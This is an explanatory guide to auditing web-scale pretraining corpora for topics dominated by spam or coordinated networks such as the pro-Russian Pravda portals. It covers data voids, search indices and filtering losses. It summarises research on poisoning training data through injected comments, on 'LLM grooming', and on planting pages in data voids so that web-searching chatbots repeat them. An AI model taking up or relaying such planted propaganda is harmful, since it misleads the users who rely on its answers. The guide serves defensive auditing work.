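# Detecting topics dominated by spam or coordinated content in web-scale pretraining data

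## What an adversarially dominated topic is and why it matters for training data

A topic is adversarially dominated when most of what a web crawler finds about it comes from spam or from coordinated sources, meaning sites or accounts that look separate but publish under common direction or from a common script. Such text can enter a large language model's pretraining corpus, the enormous body of text from which the model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word. Much of the corpus comes from the open web, where anyone can publish in any quantity. The corpus may have very little spam or coordinated content overall, yet that content can be nearly all the model reads about one disputed laboratory or one small country's election.

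### How a pretraining corpus is made

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of crawled web pages going back to 2008. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models from 2019 to 2023 and found that at least 30 had trained on some filtered version of the archive. The real count may well be higher, because OpenAI and Meta had by then stopped disclosing the training data of some newer models. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens (words and word fragments) for GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI made ChatGPT.

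The first step is crawling. Common Crawl keeps a database of known web addresses, about 25 billion of them in August 2023, and its crawler fetches a selection each month. It fetched three to five billion pages a month in the years Baack studied, and nearer 2 billion according to *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). The selection favours domains that many others link to, directly or through a few steps, and the crawler takes more pages from better-connected domains. Common Crawl removes almost nothing for its content, on the principle that researchers studying hate speech, for example, need access to it. It makes an exception for spam, partly because, as its director told Baack, a crawler can enter a "domain park", a web of connected junk pages, and end up collecting 80% of its pages there.

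The next step is to extract text from the archive, which holds each page as raw HTML and has a second set of files for the plain text. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, judged the plain-text files too poor for its corpus, the Pile, because menu item names were scattered through them, so it extracted the text from the HTML itself. Some pages yield no text at all because Common Crawl's crawler does not run JavaScript and so misses articles that load through a script. DFRLab found this problem in archived pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that redistribute state media.

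Deduplication then removes repeated text. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for a model covering 34 European languages. The team deletes repeated lines, marks a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences have already appeared in the data, and drops a document if more than half of its paragraphs are duplicates. A step like this reduces the number of copies when a network posts one English article on forty sites, but does little when the article appears in forty languages, because a translation shares almost no word sequences with its original. The team had too much English text to run the paragraph comparison, so it relied on whatever deduplication the original compilers had done.

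Quality filters, the rules or classifiers that keep or drop a document, usually come last, though teams vary the order and many also block listed web addresses at the start. Bergmanis and colleagues drop texts of fewer than 50 words and texts with unusual proportions of digits, capitals or punctuation. EleutherAI trained a classifier to keep pages resembling those that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. Both kinds of filter respond to form and style, so a tidy news report from a propaganda outlet can pass. After applying blacklists of propaganda sites, Bergmanis and colleagues still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in their Russian data. They sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters by vocabulary and removed the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, about 5% of the Russian documents. This method can easily discard honest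 histories of the war along with propaganda, since both can use similar vocabulary.

### The working definition

Let *n* be the number of documents on a topic that come from coordinated or spam sources, and *m* the number of all other documents on that topic. The working measure of dominance is the share

*n* / (*n* + *m*).

In a hypothetical corpus of one billion documents, a single network supplies 100,000, or 0.01%. Of these, 60,000 are about a disputed referendum in one border town, and all other sources combined have contributed 20,000 pages about it. The network's share of the topic is 60,000 / 80,000, or 75%. If the network's 60,000 pages had instead been about an American presidential election, on which the corpus held two million other documents, its share would have been 60,000 / 2,060,000, or just under 3%.

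An auditor can therefore learn almost nothing about a topic from a corpus-wide percentage. Whether a network dominates a topic depends as much on the amount of independent writing about it as on the network's size. A source is independent if it neither copies its text from another source in the count nor takes direction from one. Topics with little credible material, which researchers call data voids, are the easiest to dominate.

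The field has no standard threshold above which a topic counts as dominated, and no benchmark for comparing audits. Baack found that model builders also lacked widely adopted guidelines on how much problematic content, and what kind, a pretraining corpus may contain. Anyone who calls a topic "dominated" therefore has to state what share of its content is spam or coordinated and explain the choice of cut-off.

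Propaganda can reach a chatbot through its training data or through live web searches. DFRLab considers training data the more lasting problem, because an operator can block an offending site at the moment of the search, whereas text that a model has already learned stays until someone retrains the model in full, at great expense. That probably overstates the case, since developers also use later tuning to suppress unwanted outputs, though Baack doubts how well this works. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, observe that filtering outputs is ineffective once the parameters are public, which leaves inspection of the training data as the main defence. Small quantities may matter too, since DFRLab cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents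 were enough to compromise a model.

### Spam, covert networks, state media and honest agreement

A large set of similar documents on one topic can have quite different origins. Commercial spam exists to earn money. Common Crawl's director says the junk pages in its domain parks are "trying to sell you blenders and stuff", and the owners of those pages have no stake in what anyone believes about the products.

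A covert influence network has a political purpose and conceals who directs it. For example, the firms in Glassbridge have republished Chinese state media content under other names to reach new audiences. Openly state-controlled media may carry the same message, but they publish it under their own names, so a reader of RT or the news agency TASS can find out that the Russian state is behind the text.

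Honest agreement superficially resembles coordinated content. A hundred newspapers report the same earthquake because it happened and each of them checked. Wire copy falls between the two. When two hundred papers reprint one agency story and credit the agency, the corpus gains one independent source and 199 copies, but nobody has deceived anyone.

The term "adversarial" is best reserved for publishers who hide the common origin of their text or game the systems that select it. Covert networks hide their origin and often game selection too, while spammers mainly game selection. An open state outlet does neither just by publishing, so auditors must decide whether to count its text towards a topic's adversarial share and state their decision, preferably by reporting that text as a separate figure. Text from people who honestly agree with each other should never be counted.

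An auditor often cannot tell from a document's wording which case applies. A TASS report is open state media on TASS's own site, but covert propaganda when an anonymous portal reprints it as local news. Glassbridge domains also carry paid press releases from ordinary advertisers. The auditor therefore has to establish who published a text and under whose direction. Flagging newspapers that happen to agree lowers precision, the share of flagged documents that truly come from coordinated or spam sources. Overlooking a well-disguised portal lowers recall, the share of all such documents in the corpus that the audit flags.

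A topic can also become dominated without anyone trying to influence a language model. Spammers were writing for search engines long before chatbots existed. In other cases, credible sources have published little or nothing on the topic. DFRLab expects RT's false stories about American biological laboratories in Ukraine to weigh heavily in a model because outlets outside Russia wrote so little on the subject. Credible publishers can worsen the shortage by blocking crawlers. Baack notes that *The New York Times* blocks Common Crawl's crawler from most or all of its pages. Every such block, however reasonable, reduces *m* without changing *n*.

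### The Pravda network

Much of the public argument about propaganda in training data concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian news portals. The first detailed account was *Portal Kombat*, a technical report published in February 2024 by VIGINUM, the French government's service against foreign information operations. *Portal Kombat* describes at least 193 sites on shared infrastructure. The oldest 147, dating from 2013 onwards, covered Russian and Ukrainian localities, often with harmless items about sport and festivals. In 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, the operators added 41 sites for Ukrainian towns. In 2023 they added five more under the Pravda name, for readers of French, German, Polish, Spanish and English.

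The sites copied all their content from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and the websites of local institutions. They ran much of it through translation software, which turned the name of the French foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, into "The Column" in one French article. Between 23 June and 19 September 2023, the five Pravda portals published 152,464 articles. The average portal had only about 31,000 visits in November 2023, or roughly three for each article published that month if the summer's pace held into the autumn.

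VIGINUM also tested how the French portal ranked in search engines. The portal did not appear among the first results for broad queries such as "France Ukraine", but it was the top Google result for the odd, specific query "leader palestine syndicate". Search ranking is not the same as corpus share, but in both, a mass publisher gains most when few others have written on a topic.

The network kept growing after the French report exposed it. EDMO's *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024) recorded a marked expansion within weeks. A year later, the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that researches disinformation, counted 182 domains and subdomains, which made up 97 distinct sites. Its report, *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), is the source of the figure of 3.6 million articles a year, which almost every later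 account repeats.

The annual figure is a rough estimate from ten sites. The researchers drew these at random from the 97 and counted the articles each published in a 48-hour window in January or early February 2025. The counts ranged from 3 (Guinea-Bissau) to 1,112 (the Serbian-language site), with a mean of 213.4. Multiplying the mean by 97 gives about 20,700 articles per 48 hours (the researchers printed 20,273), or more than 3.6 million a year. One site supplied over half the articles in the sample, so the standard error is about half the mean and the true rate could be far from the estimate. The researchers thought the estimate was too low because their sample missed the busiest sites. The portal for the United States alone published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together.

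The figure of 3.6 million articles a year for the Pravda network is extrapolated from a few winter days in 2025. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported it as a count for the previous year, "3,600,000 articles in 2024", in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, written for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Altemir Marinas and colleagues then repeated it in that form. The figure also includes duplicates. The American Sunlight Project often found identical articles on several of the network's sites, and deduplication would remove many of those copies before training. DFRLab found Pravda pages in Common Crawl, though far fewer than the network publishes, and it warns that a page in the archive did not necessarily reach any particular model.

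### The claim that the network targets language models

VIGINUM's analysis described techniques for reaching a wide audience and did not discuss language models. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project offered another interpretation, which it called *LLM grooming*. The term refers to publishing in bulk so that language models, rather than human readers, take up the content. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) uses the term more loosely, applying it to attempts to influence chatbots' answers by targeting searches with few legitimate results. These attempts need not involve training data.

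The American Sunlight Project inferred the motive from how the sites work. They have no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling, so human readers seem an unlikely audience, while the volume and duplication suit automated crawlers. The project also noted that the network dates from February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and that its pages were optimised for search engines. Both points are weak evidence, because VIGINUM traced the wider network back to 2013 and publishers optimise for search engines to reach people. The project wrote only that the network "may" be engaged in grooming, and it described two further motives that could operate alongside it: saturating the web so that people and secondary sources such as Wikipedia pick up the content, and making claims more believable by having people see them in several places.

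Sadeghi and Blachez put it more firmly, writing that NewsGuard had "confirmed" a deliberate strategy aimed at AI models. They quoted John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling a conference of Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". The remark shows that the idea was circulating in Moscow by January 2025, but it is not testimony from whoever runs the Pravda portals. DFRLab calls the intention "almost certain", but it also cites no statement or document from the operators, so the intention remains a plausible inference.

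The evidence on effects is mixed as well. NewsGuard's audit of ten chatbots found that they repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found little sign of grooming and attributed the occasional references to Kremlin-linked sites to gaps in credible information. The study gave 13 prompts to four chatbots; 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to such sites, according to a University of Technology Sydney summary (UTS, 2025). The choice of prompts may explain much of the difference between 33% and 5%. Both tests examined finished chatbots, which can search the web while they answer, so neither isolates what a model learned from its pretraining corpus.

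## Choosing which version of the corpus to audit and dividing it into topics

An auditor has to search the text itself to find out what a model could have learned in pretraining. The auditor can search the raw crawl, the extracted text or the filtered corpus. These versions differ in how hard they are to search and in what the auditor can conclude from a match.

### Three versions of the corpus

The raw crawl is the cheapest version to start with, because Common Crawl publishes a table with one row for every page it captured. The guide to Common Crawl's *URL Index* describes columns for each page's address, domain, language, capture time and position in the archive files, but none for its text. An auditor can query the table through AWS Athena, an Amazon service that runs database queries on stored files. The table for one monthly crawl holds about 300 GB, so reading all of it would have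 cost about $1.50 in September 2025, and most queries read far less. Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models, has a copy of the table for April 2026. A count over all 2.19 billion rows there took a few minutes and cost a few cents.

An auditor with a list of suspect domains can use the table to count the pages the crawler took from each one, by language and month. Finding every page on a topic is much harder because the only searchable words are those in the web addresses. The auditor can fetch and read individual pages from the archive, but not billions of them. The counts depend on the crawler's schedule and on which sites allow it, so they don't indicate readership.

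Searching a corpus by topic requires its extracted text and an index of that text. A published corpus may not be searchable. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), an essay by one of the developers of the search engine infini-gram, explains that Hugging Face's own search function does not work on datasets of a dozen terabytes. Infini-gram was built to fill this gap, and its successor covers more text at lower cost. In *Infini-gram mini*, the paper on that successor, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed the text of three Common Crawl crawls from January to March 2025 (28 TB in all) and two filtered corpora, the Pile and DCLM-baseline.

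Engines of this kind build on a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the characters that follow. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the program can count them by finding the first and last, without reading the whole corpus. The drawback is that the index can take a lot of storage. The original infini-gram needed one about six times the size of the text. Infini-gram mini stores only every 32nd entry, plus a compressed rearrangement of the text from which it can compute the rest, and its index is 44% of the size of the text. Xu and colleagues built theirs in 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors, and they estimate that all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 machine-days. Counting a short phrase takes less than half a second.

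The engine finds only exact matches, so it misses a name with a changed letter or a different transliteration. It counts occurrences rather than documents, so a page that repeats a name ten times adds ten to the total. To count documents, an auditor has to retrieve the matches and group them by page.

A match in the filtered corpus is the best evidence of the three if the model was trained on that corpus. An auditor can check this directly for a few open models. The public service described in infini-gram's *API Endpoint* includes an index of the training data (3.16 billion documents, 4.6 trillion tokens) for OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) describes a full-text index of 8.6 trillion tokens, or 58% of the training data, for Apertus, a Swiss open model. Even there, a match is not quite proof, because the developers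 processed the data further before training. For closed models, the open corpora are only a proxy for the training data.

The Apertus index uses Elasticsearch, a general-purpose search engine that splits text into words and can find misspellings and near matches as well as exact phrases. Altemir Marinas and colleagues used it to index 1.5 TB of filtered text in German, Swiss German, French and Italian. The German part, 634 GB, took nearly eight hours to index, and every search then took less than two seconds. Their program accepts hundreds or thousands of keywords and returns the passage around each match, so a reader can tell a page that repeats a rumour from one that debunks it. The main index ignores accents, so it treats the French words *pêche* (fishing) and *péché* (sin) as identical, but a separate field keeps the exact text.

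Filtering can change how common a subject is. The examples in infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* show 893,632 occurrences of "University of Washington" in a single 2025 crawl and 3,202,538 in DCLM, a filtered corpus. Given the sizes Xu and colleagues report for the two corpora, the phrase is about twice as frequent per terabyte in DCLM. DCLM draws on older crawls, so filtering may not be the only cause.

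### How much of a crawl reaches the training data

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured the losses between crawl and corpus with an analysis they call HalfLife. They studied text that outsiders add to other people's web pages. The probability that such text ends up in a training corpus is the product of three factors:

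P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered).

P(injectable) is the probability that an outsider can place text on a given page. P(captured) is the probability that text placed on the page remains after crawling and extraction. P(not filtered) is the probability that captured text passes the corpus's filters.

Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and detected public comments on 3.4% of them. To measure later losses without altering live websites, they replaced the comments in archived copies with short test passages and ran the copies through the software behind Dolma 3, the Allen Institute's open corpus. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the passages. The rule-based filters kept 28.8% of the remaining pages, the English-language filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Together, the three filters kept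 5.5% of the pages that reached them.

Out of 100,000 crawled pages, about 3,400 have comments. About 2,440 of these still contain the test passage after extraction, and about 134 reach the finished corpus. That is 0.13% overall, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. Graf and colleagues point out that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison shows that a small survival rate can still leave a lot of text, though it is loose because one percentage refers to crawled pages and the other to documents in a finished corpus.

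The 3.4% figure probably overestimates P(injectable), because many sites with comments do not let anyone post them. In a larger count, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments (23%) had a form that required no account. The filtering figures come from a single pipeline, which also discards most text in other languages. They do not apply to a propaganda network's own sites, where the operator controls the whole page and the filters assess a complete article. An auditor of those sites would have to measure the losses again, but could estimate each stage separately in the same way.

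Programmatic advertisements, which an automated auction places on a page as it loads, can disappear completely from crawled text. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's archive and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the crawler does not run the scripts that fill them. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that does run scripts, most slots filled, but about three-quarters of them held frames from other sites, whose contents text extraction cannot reach. Only 5.6% contained text in the page itself, and that text was automatic links from Google and stray code, none of it from an advertiser. An auditor who judged these pages by what a human visitor sees would greatly overestimate the advertising in the corpus.

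Filtering losses matter most to an audit when some sources lose a larger share of their pages than others. Suppose a crawl has 1,000 pages on a topic from a coordinated network and 1,000 from everyone else. If the filters keep 30% of the network's tidy articles and 10% of the other pages, many of which are forum threads and short notices, the finished corpus has 300 pages from the network and 100 from other sources. The network's share rises from 50% to 75%, whereas it would fall to 25% if the survival rates were reversed. An auditor who measures the share in the raw crawl can therefore overestimate or underestimate the share in the finished corpus. In Dolma 3, a page's survival also depends on the topic a classifier assigns to it, because the quality threshold varies by topic.

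Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase 300 documents containing a claim that one company or product was better than another, and the claim survived in 65.3% of them. Searching a rewritten corpus for the original sentences would miss many of these documents. An auditor who has both versions should search the original text and then check the rewritten versions of the matches by hand.

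### Ways to define a topic

Keywords are the simplest way to define a topic. They work with any full-text index, anyone can repeat the search, and researchers have used them to compare match rates across topics in CulturaX, a multilingual web corpus. But writers often choose different terms depending on which side they support. A search for "special military operation" will return far more pro-Kremlin text about the war in Ukraine than a search for "Russian invasion", so the choice of phrase can determine the result. A keyword list should include the terms that each side uses and neutral names of people and places. It will still miss pages that discuss the subject in other words.

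A classifier doesn't depend on particular phrases because it uses the whole page. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduced WebOrganizer, which sorts pages into 24 topics, such as Politics and Health, and separately into 24 formats, such as News Article. The researchers wrote the definitions and revised them after seeing how a large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, applied them to sample pages. Running that model on a whole corpus would take too much compute, so they trained a far smaller one to reproduce its labels. The small model matched 93.5% of the large one's topic labels overall, and 87.1% in the worst category. Both figures cover only the 86% of pages on which the large model was at least 75% confident, so accuracy on ambiguous pages is probably lower.

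Wettig and colleagues also used WebOrganizer to measure how quality filters change the mix of topics. Politics made up 7.9% of their cleaned corpus, but 8.5% after the FineWeb-Edu filter, which selects for educational value, and 12.4% after the DCLM filter. Entertainment fell from 8.1% to 1.6% with the FineWeb-Edu filter and rose to 8.8% with the DCLM filter.

WebOrganizer's main defect for this kind of audit is that its categories are huge. Politics covers elections, protests and geopolitical disputes worldwide. Each page also gets only one topic, so reports about an alleged weapons laboratory might be split among Politics, Health and Science & Technology, depending on their emphasis. The underlying model was built for English. The Spam / Ads format helps find keyword-stuffed junk, but a well-written article from a coordinated network would normally be classified as news. Wettig and colleagues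 say that 24 categories can obscure important phenomena, and they suggest dividing topics into subtopics.

Clustering groups documents without a predefined list of categories. A model first converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together, and an algorithm then divides the documents into groups. Wettig and colleagues made 24 clusters this way and compared them with their own topic and format labels using normalised mutual information, which is 0 when two ways of sorting are unrelated and 1 when they coincide. The values were 0.46 for topics and 0.13 for formats, and 576 finer clusters gave nearly the same results. Clusters thus follow subject matter fairly well and could reveal a topic that no auditor thought to look for, but someone has to read samples to find out what each one contains. An algorithm may also put a network's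 templated articles in a cluster of their own, apart from independent articles on the same event. That cluster would look completely dominated by the network even if the network supplied only a small part of the event's coverage.

An auditor can also start from questions that users ask and treat the documents relevant to each question as a topic. This ties the audit to what people might ask a chatbot, and one question can isolate a subject too narrow for any general list. Suitable questions are hard to get because companies hold the logs of real conversations, and questions that an auditor invents tend to reflect what the auditor already suspects. If the search program returns the 100 closest documents, every topic will contain 100 documents, however many relevant ones are in the corpus. The method can also miss pages that don't answer any question a user would ask, even though a model may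 learn a claim from them.

In practice, the methods work best together. Clusters or a classifier can suggest areas to examine, and keywords can then define narrower topics within them. A person should read a sample from each topic before anyone counts sources, because irrelevant pages usually inflate the count of independent sources and make a dominated topic look less dominated than it is.

### How topic size changes the result

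The same corpus can look clean or badly compromised depending on how broadly the auditor defines each topic. In the invented example below, each topic is part of the one above it.

| Topic | Documents | From the network | Network's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Politics | 10,000,000 | 30,000 | 0.3% |
| Elections in one region of Europe | 400,000 | 12,000 | 3% |
| One country's 2024 election | 12,000 | 7,200 | 60% |
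| A rumour about the firm that printed the ballots | 12 | 9 | 75% |

An auditor using WebOrganizer's categories would find 0.3% and look no further. The problem shows up only when topics are as narrow as a single election, on which the network has written more than everyone else combined.

Narrowing the topic further raises the network's share but makes the evidence much weaker. Nine of the 12 documents about the ballot printer come from the network, and one wrong label would change the share by 8 percentage points. The result is also weak evidence about any other crawl. If the 12 documents were independent draws from a larger body of text, a 95% confidence interval for the network's share would run from about 47% to 91%. The real uncertainty is greater because the documents are not independent, since one operator may have posted all nine on the same afternoon.

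Small topics also make sampling risky. Altemir Marinas and colleagues note that an earlier study of harmful content examined only 1% of Common Crawl's files because of limited hardware, and warn that samples can miss rare but important clusters. A 1% sample of the invented corpus would contain about 120 documents on the election, enough to notice the network, but probably none about the ballot printer. This is a strong reason to build a full index when the topics are narrow.

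There is no agreed minimum size for a topic, so it is sensible to publish the number of documents beside every share and to combine very small related topics, such as all the rumours about one election. Auditors should also fix topic boundaries before they look at who wrote the documents. Otherwise, they could make almost any network look dominant by shrinking a topic until it contains little except that network's pages.

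### Languages, dates and units of counting

Combining languages dilutes a network's share of a topic, just as using a broad category does. Suppose a network wrote 1,000 of the 50,000 English documents on a topic and 300 of the 400 Lithuanian ones. Its shares are 2% and 75%, but its combined share is 2.6%. Graf and colleagues expect languages with little text online to be easier to saturate. Splitting by language is straightforward for crawls since September 2018, when Common Crawl added a column to its table for the languages its software detected on each page. For older crawls, the auditor has to run a language detector on the text. The auditor also needs a rule for pages with several languages, which may otherwise be counted more than once.

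Dates help show whether a network published on a topic before independent writers did. But the Common Crawl table records when a page was captured, so a 2015 article fetched in 2025 appears under 2025. Publication dates have to come from the page or its URL, and a dishonest publisher can falsify them. The crawler may also capture the same page in several months, so an auditor who pools monthly crawls should remove the repeats. Otherwise, the count will be biased toward the sites the crawler visits most often.

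Whether a topic counts as dominated can depend on whether the audit measures documents or tokens. If a topic has 60 network posts of 300 tokens each and 40 independent articles of 1,500 tokens each, the network has 60% of the documents but only 23% of the tokens. Token counts are closer to the model's actual exposure, because training proceeds token by token. Documents are easier to check by hand and fit the working definition of dominance. Reporting both takes little extra work once the data are in place. *Dolma3*, a table published for the Dolma 3 corpus, gives a topic, format, domain, language, year and token count for each document. It needs checking before use, because one row gives a length of 12 characters for a page of 377 words.

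Counting sites prevents one prolific publisher from dominating the total, but a site is hard to define. Counting by registered domain, the part of an address that someone buys, groups every blog on Google's Blogger service under blogspot.com, as Hugging Face notes. It would also merge the Pravda network portals that are subdomains of a single domain. Counting by full host name separates the blogs but makes those portals look like independent outlets. There are also too many sites to review one by one. In a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl, Wettig and colleagues found about 18,500 domains with more than 1,000 documents each and 14.7 million with fewer. An auditor can realistically group sites by owner only after narrowing the corpus to a topic, which may leave a few hundred sites.

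## Finding topics that have few independent sources

A web corpus covers too many narrow topics for anyone to review them all source by source. An auditor can start with topics that have few independent sources, because a coordinated network needs only a handful of pages to dominate them. Much of the method comes from research on search engines, since people who manipulate search results have looked for such topics for years.

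### Data voids and their five types

Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" for these gaps. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies the term to searches for which the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". One example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of about 500 people. Bing and Google both reported tens of thousands of results for the name, so a simple document count would not have shown a shortage. But most of the first page came from weather, property and directory sites that generate a page for every town in the country, and anyone could have reached that page with a new website and a little search optimisation.

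Golebiewski and boyd's 2019 edition of *Data Voids* distinguishes five types of data void. A *breaking news* void opens when an event leads people to search for a name that hardly anyone has written about. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, users of Twitter and Reddit linked first the town and then the gunman to Antifa, a left-wing movement. Within hours, *Newsweek* had run a headline attributing the claim to far-right media, but search pages cut off the part of the headline that contained the attribution.

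*Strategic new terms* are phrases that manipulators coin, surround with their own pages and then push into wider use. The man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015 wrote that he had typed "black on white crime" into Google and found the site of a white supremacist group. Few people outside such groups used the phrase on websites. News coverage of the murders later added other sources that used the phrase, and white nationalists moved on to a different one.

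*Outdated terms* cause trouble because writers abandon them before the public stops searching for them. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "social justice", where hostile writers who mocked "social justice warriors" gradually displaced activists and institutions. *Fragmented concepts* are closely related ideas that different camps describe in different words. During a Vatican abuse scandal in the summer of 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" led to separate groups of pages with different political slants. *Problematic queries* are disturbing questions that reputable writers seldom address in the words searchers use. For this reason, "Did the Holocaust happen?" once led searchers to Holocaust deniers.

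The types overlap. Guerra and colleagues treat "black on white crime" as a strategic new term, whereas the 2018 edition listed it among problematic search terms. For a corpus audit, the type matters less than whether sources are scarce for a whole subject or only for a phrase. Historians have written a vast amount about the Holocaust, so a corpus can have plenty of good material on the subject but little that contains the denier's question. Searching for the phrase would reveal a void that searching only for the subject would miss, so it makes sense to count sources both ways.

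### How researchers detect voids in search

Detection compares how many people are searching for a topic with how much credible material they could find. *The spike and the long tail* (EC, Copeland and colleagues, 2020) plots search interest from Google Trends against Wikipedia edits and news stories from Media Cloud, an archive of online journalism. The search terms were already known for misinformation, so the method traced the history of known gaps in credible material and did not discover new ones.

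When rumours spread that the 2020 Iowa caucuses were rigged, several large outlets addressed them as searches rose or slightly before. After Sutherland Springs, *The Washington Post* and FactCheck.org corrected the Antifa story only hours or days after searches had died down, although some smaller outlets were quicker. "Crisis actor" is a term for someone who plays a victim in emergency drills, but from 2012 conspiracy theorists applied it to real victims of shootings. It drew a low but steady number of searches until 2018, when a school shooting in Florida made it famous and the press debunked the claim. EC and colleagues concluded that slow voids may do more harm than sudden ones. Slow voids are probably the greater concern for training data too, because a corpus built from years of crawls will usually include the later corrections to a breaking story.

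Mannino, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Data void exploits*, proposed lightweight measures for tracking both an attempt to exploit a data void and the effort to counter it. Their software, in huda-lab's *Data Void Exploits* repository, saves the top Google results for a query at intervals and retrieves the pages. A language model and a human reviewer label each page, and the program displays how the results change. The team used it for a case study of searches about Nellie Ohr, an American researcher caught up in a political controversy. They also simulated a game in which a "disinformer" and a "mitigator", each with limited resources, take turns adding content to try to outrank each other. An auditor could apply the same labels to documents in a corpus, but a corpus has no equivalent of the search rankings, because training does not present documents as a ranked list.

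Google once ran its own detector, placing a warning above search results when it had low confidence in their overall quality. For *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), Robertson, Williams and colleagues collected 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media and ran them all in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. The warning appeared for 0.021% of queries in the first round, 0.015% in the second and none in the third. The average quality of the results had barely changed, so the researchers suspect that Google dropped the feature. Platformer's *Google gives up on data voids* points out that the warnings disappeared weeks before an American presidential election.

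The warnings were an unreliable sign of voids even while they were in use. Robertson and colleagues repeated the 301 queries that had first triggered a warning, and on average 3.2% of the queries showing a warning had lost it about four hours later. Queries limited to a named website never triggered a warning, even when the site had a quality score of zero.

The researchers then trained a model to predict the warning from a query and its results. It classified between 0.44% and 1.16% of result pages as low-quality voids, or 29 to 58 times as many as Google had marked. A much simpler rule flagged 0.63% to 0.83% of pages by checking whether the average quality score of a page's domains fell below a cut-off, though the two methods may not have flagged the same pages. The simple rule is attractive for corpus work because it needs only a list of domains and their ratings, but most small sites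 have no rating, especially those in less common languages.

Guerra and colleagues needed a stricter test because they wanted to plant pages in voids and see whether chatbots with web search would use them. Two of them drafted 90 short invented claims across the five types and five subject areas, and the others asked ChatGPT-5.2 for all information relevant to each claim. If the model searched the web and returned little or nothing, the claim counted as a possible void. They relaxed the test for fragmented concepts, since a search for an odd synonym such as "dual-proof login" should find pages on two-factor authentication. The researchers voted on every claim, discussed the votes in three hour-long meetings and kept 56.

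The team rejected the 34 claims for different reasons. It dropped "hysteria" as an outdated term because a search returned plenty of authoritative material, which meant it was not a void, but dropped others because they might cause harm or fitted more than one type. The check also relied on one chatbot's searches, and a chatbot may find nothing because it searched badly. An auditor with a full index of a corpus can count the documents directly and should use a chatbot only to suggest candidates.

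### Adapting the method to a corpus

The auditor first needs topics that people ask about. Chatbot companies hold the best evidence, and Alyukov and colleagues suggest that these companies publish aggregated usage data. Search queries are a substitute, as are the prompts to "look it up" that Robertson and colleagues gathered from social media, though these prompts lean towards conspiracy theories. The auditor groups questions with the same meaning and records how often each group occurs. Google Trends alone can't provide these counts because it scales each term against its own peak, so a term with 50 searches can have the same score as one with 50 million.

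The auditor then counts the credible independent sources on each topic. They retrieve the relevant documents, discard pages that only mention the subject, merge copies of the same text and group sites that share an owner. A list of site ratings can separate credible sources from the rest. It is best to count unrated sites separately and report a range, such as "3 credible sources, or 11 if every unrated site is credible". A plain count gives a site with one short notice the same weight as one with a hundred reports. The effective number of sources can correct this because it accounts for how much each source contributes.

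Repeating the count for successive crawls shows whether a shortage of independent sources lasts. On average, only about 36% of the URLs that Google returned in October 2023 for the queries in Robertson and colleagues' study still appeared five months later. Common Crawl's selection of pages also changes from month to month, so a topic that loses half its sources in one crawl may regain them in the next. An auditor should treat a shortage as real only if it appears in several crawls, and should count the suspect sources over the same period to see whether they appeared before the other sources.

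The last step is to rank the topics. If *d* is the number of times people asked about a topic in a given period and *s* is the number of credible independent sources, a simple score is

*d* / (*s* + 1).

Adding one avoids division by zero when a topic has no credible source. The figures below are invented.

| Topic | Questions (*d*) | Credible sources (*s*) | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A national election | 2,000,000 | 9,999 | 200 |
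| A rumour about the ballot printer | 600 | 2 | 200 |
| The history of a village | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The election and the rumour tie, although a network could dominate the rumour with ten pages but would need 10,000 sites to outnumber the sources on the election. A better procedure is to keep only topics with fewer than, say, ten credible sources and sort them by demand. Any such limit is arbitrary, so the auditor should state it and try others. The auditor should also check a random sample of topics that almost nobody asks about, because manipulators who coin a term publish their pages before they create demand for it.

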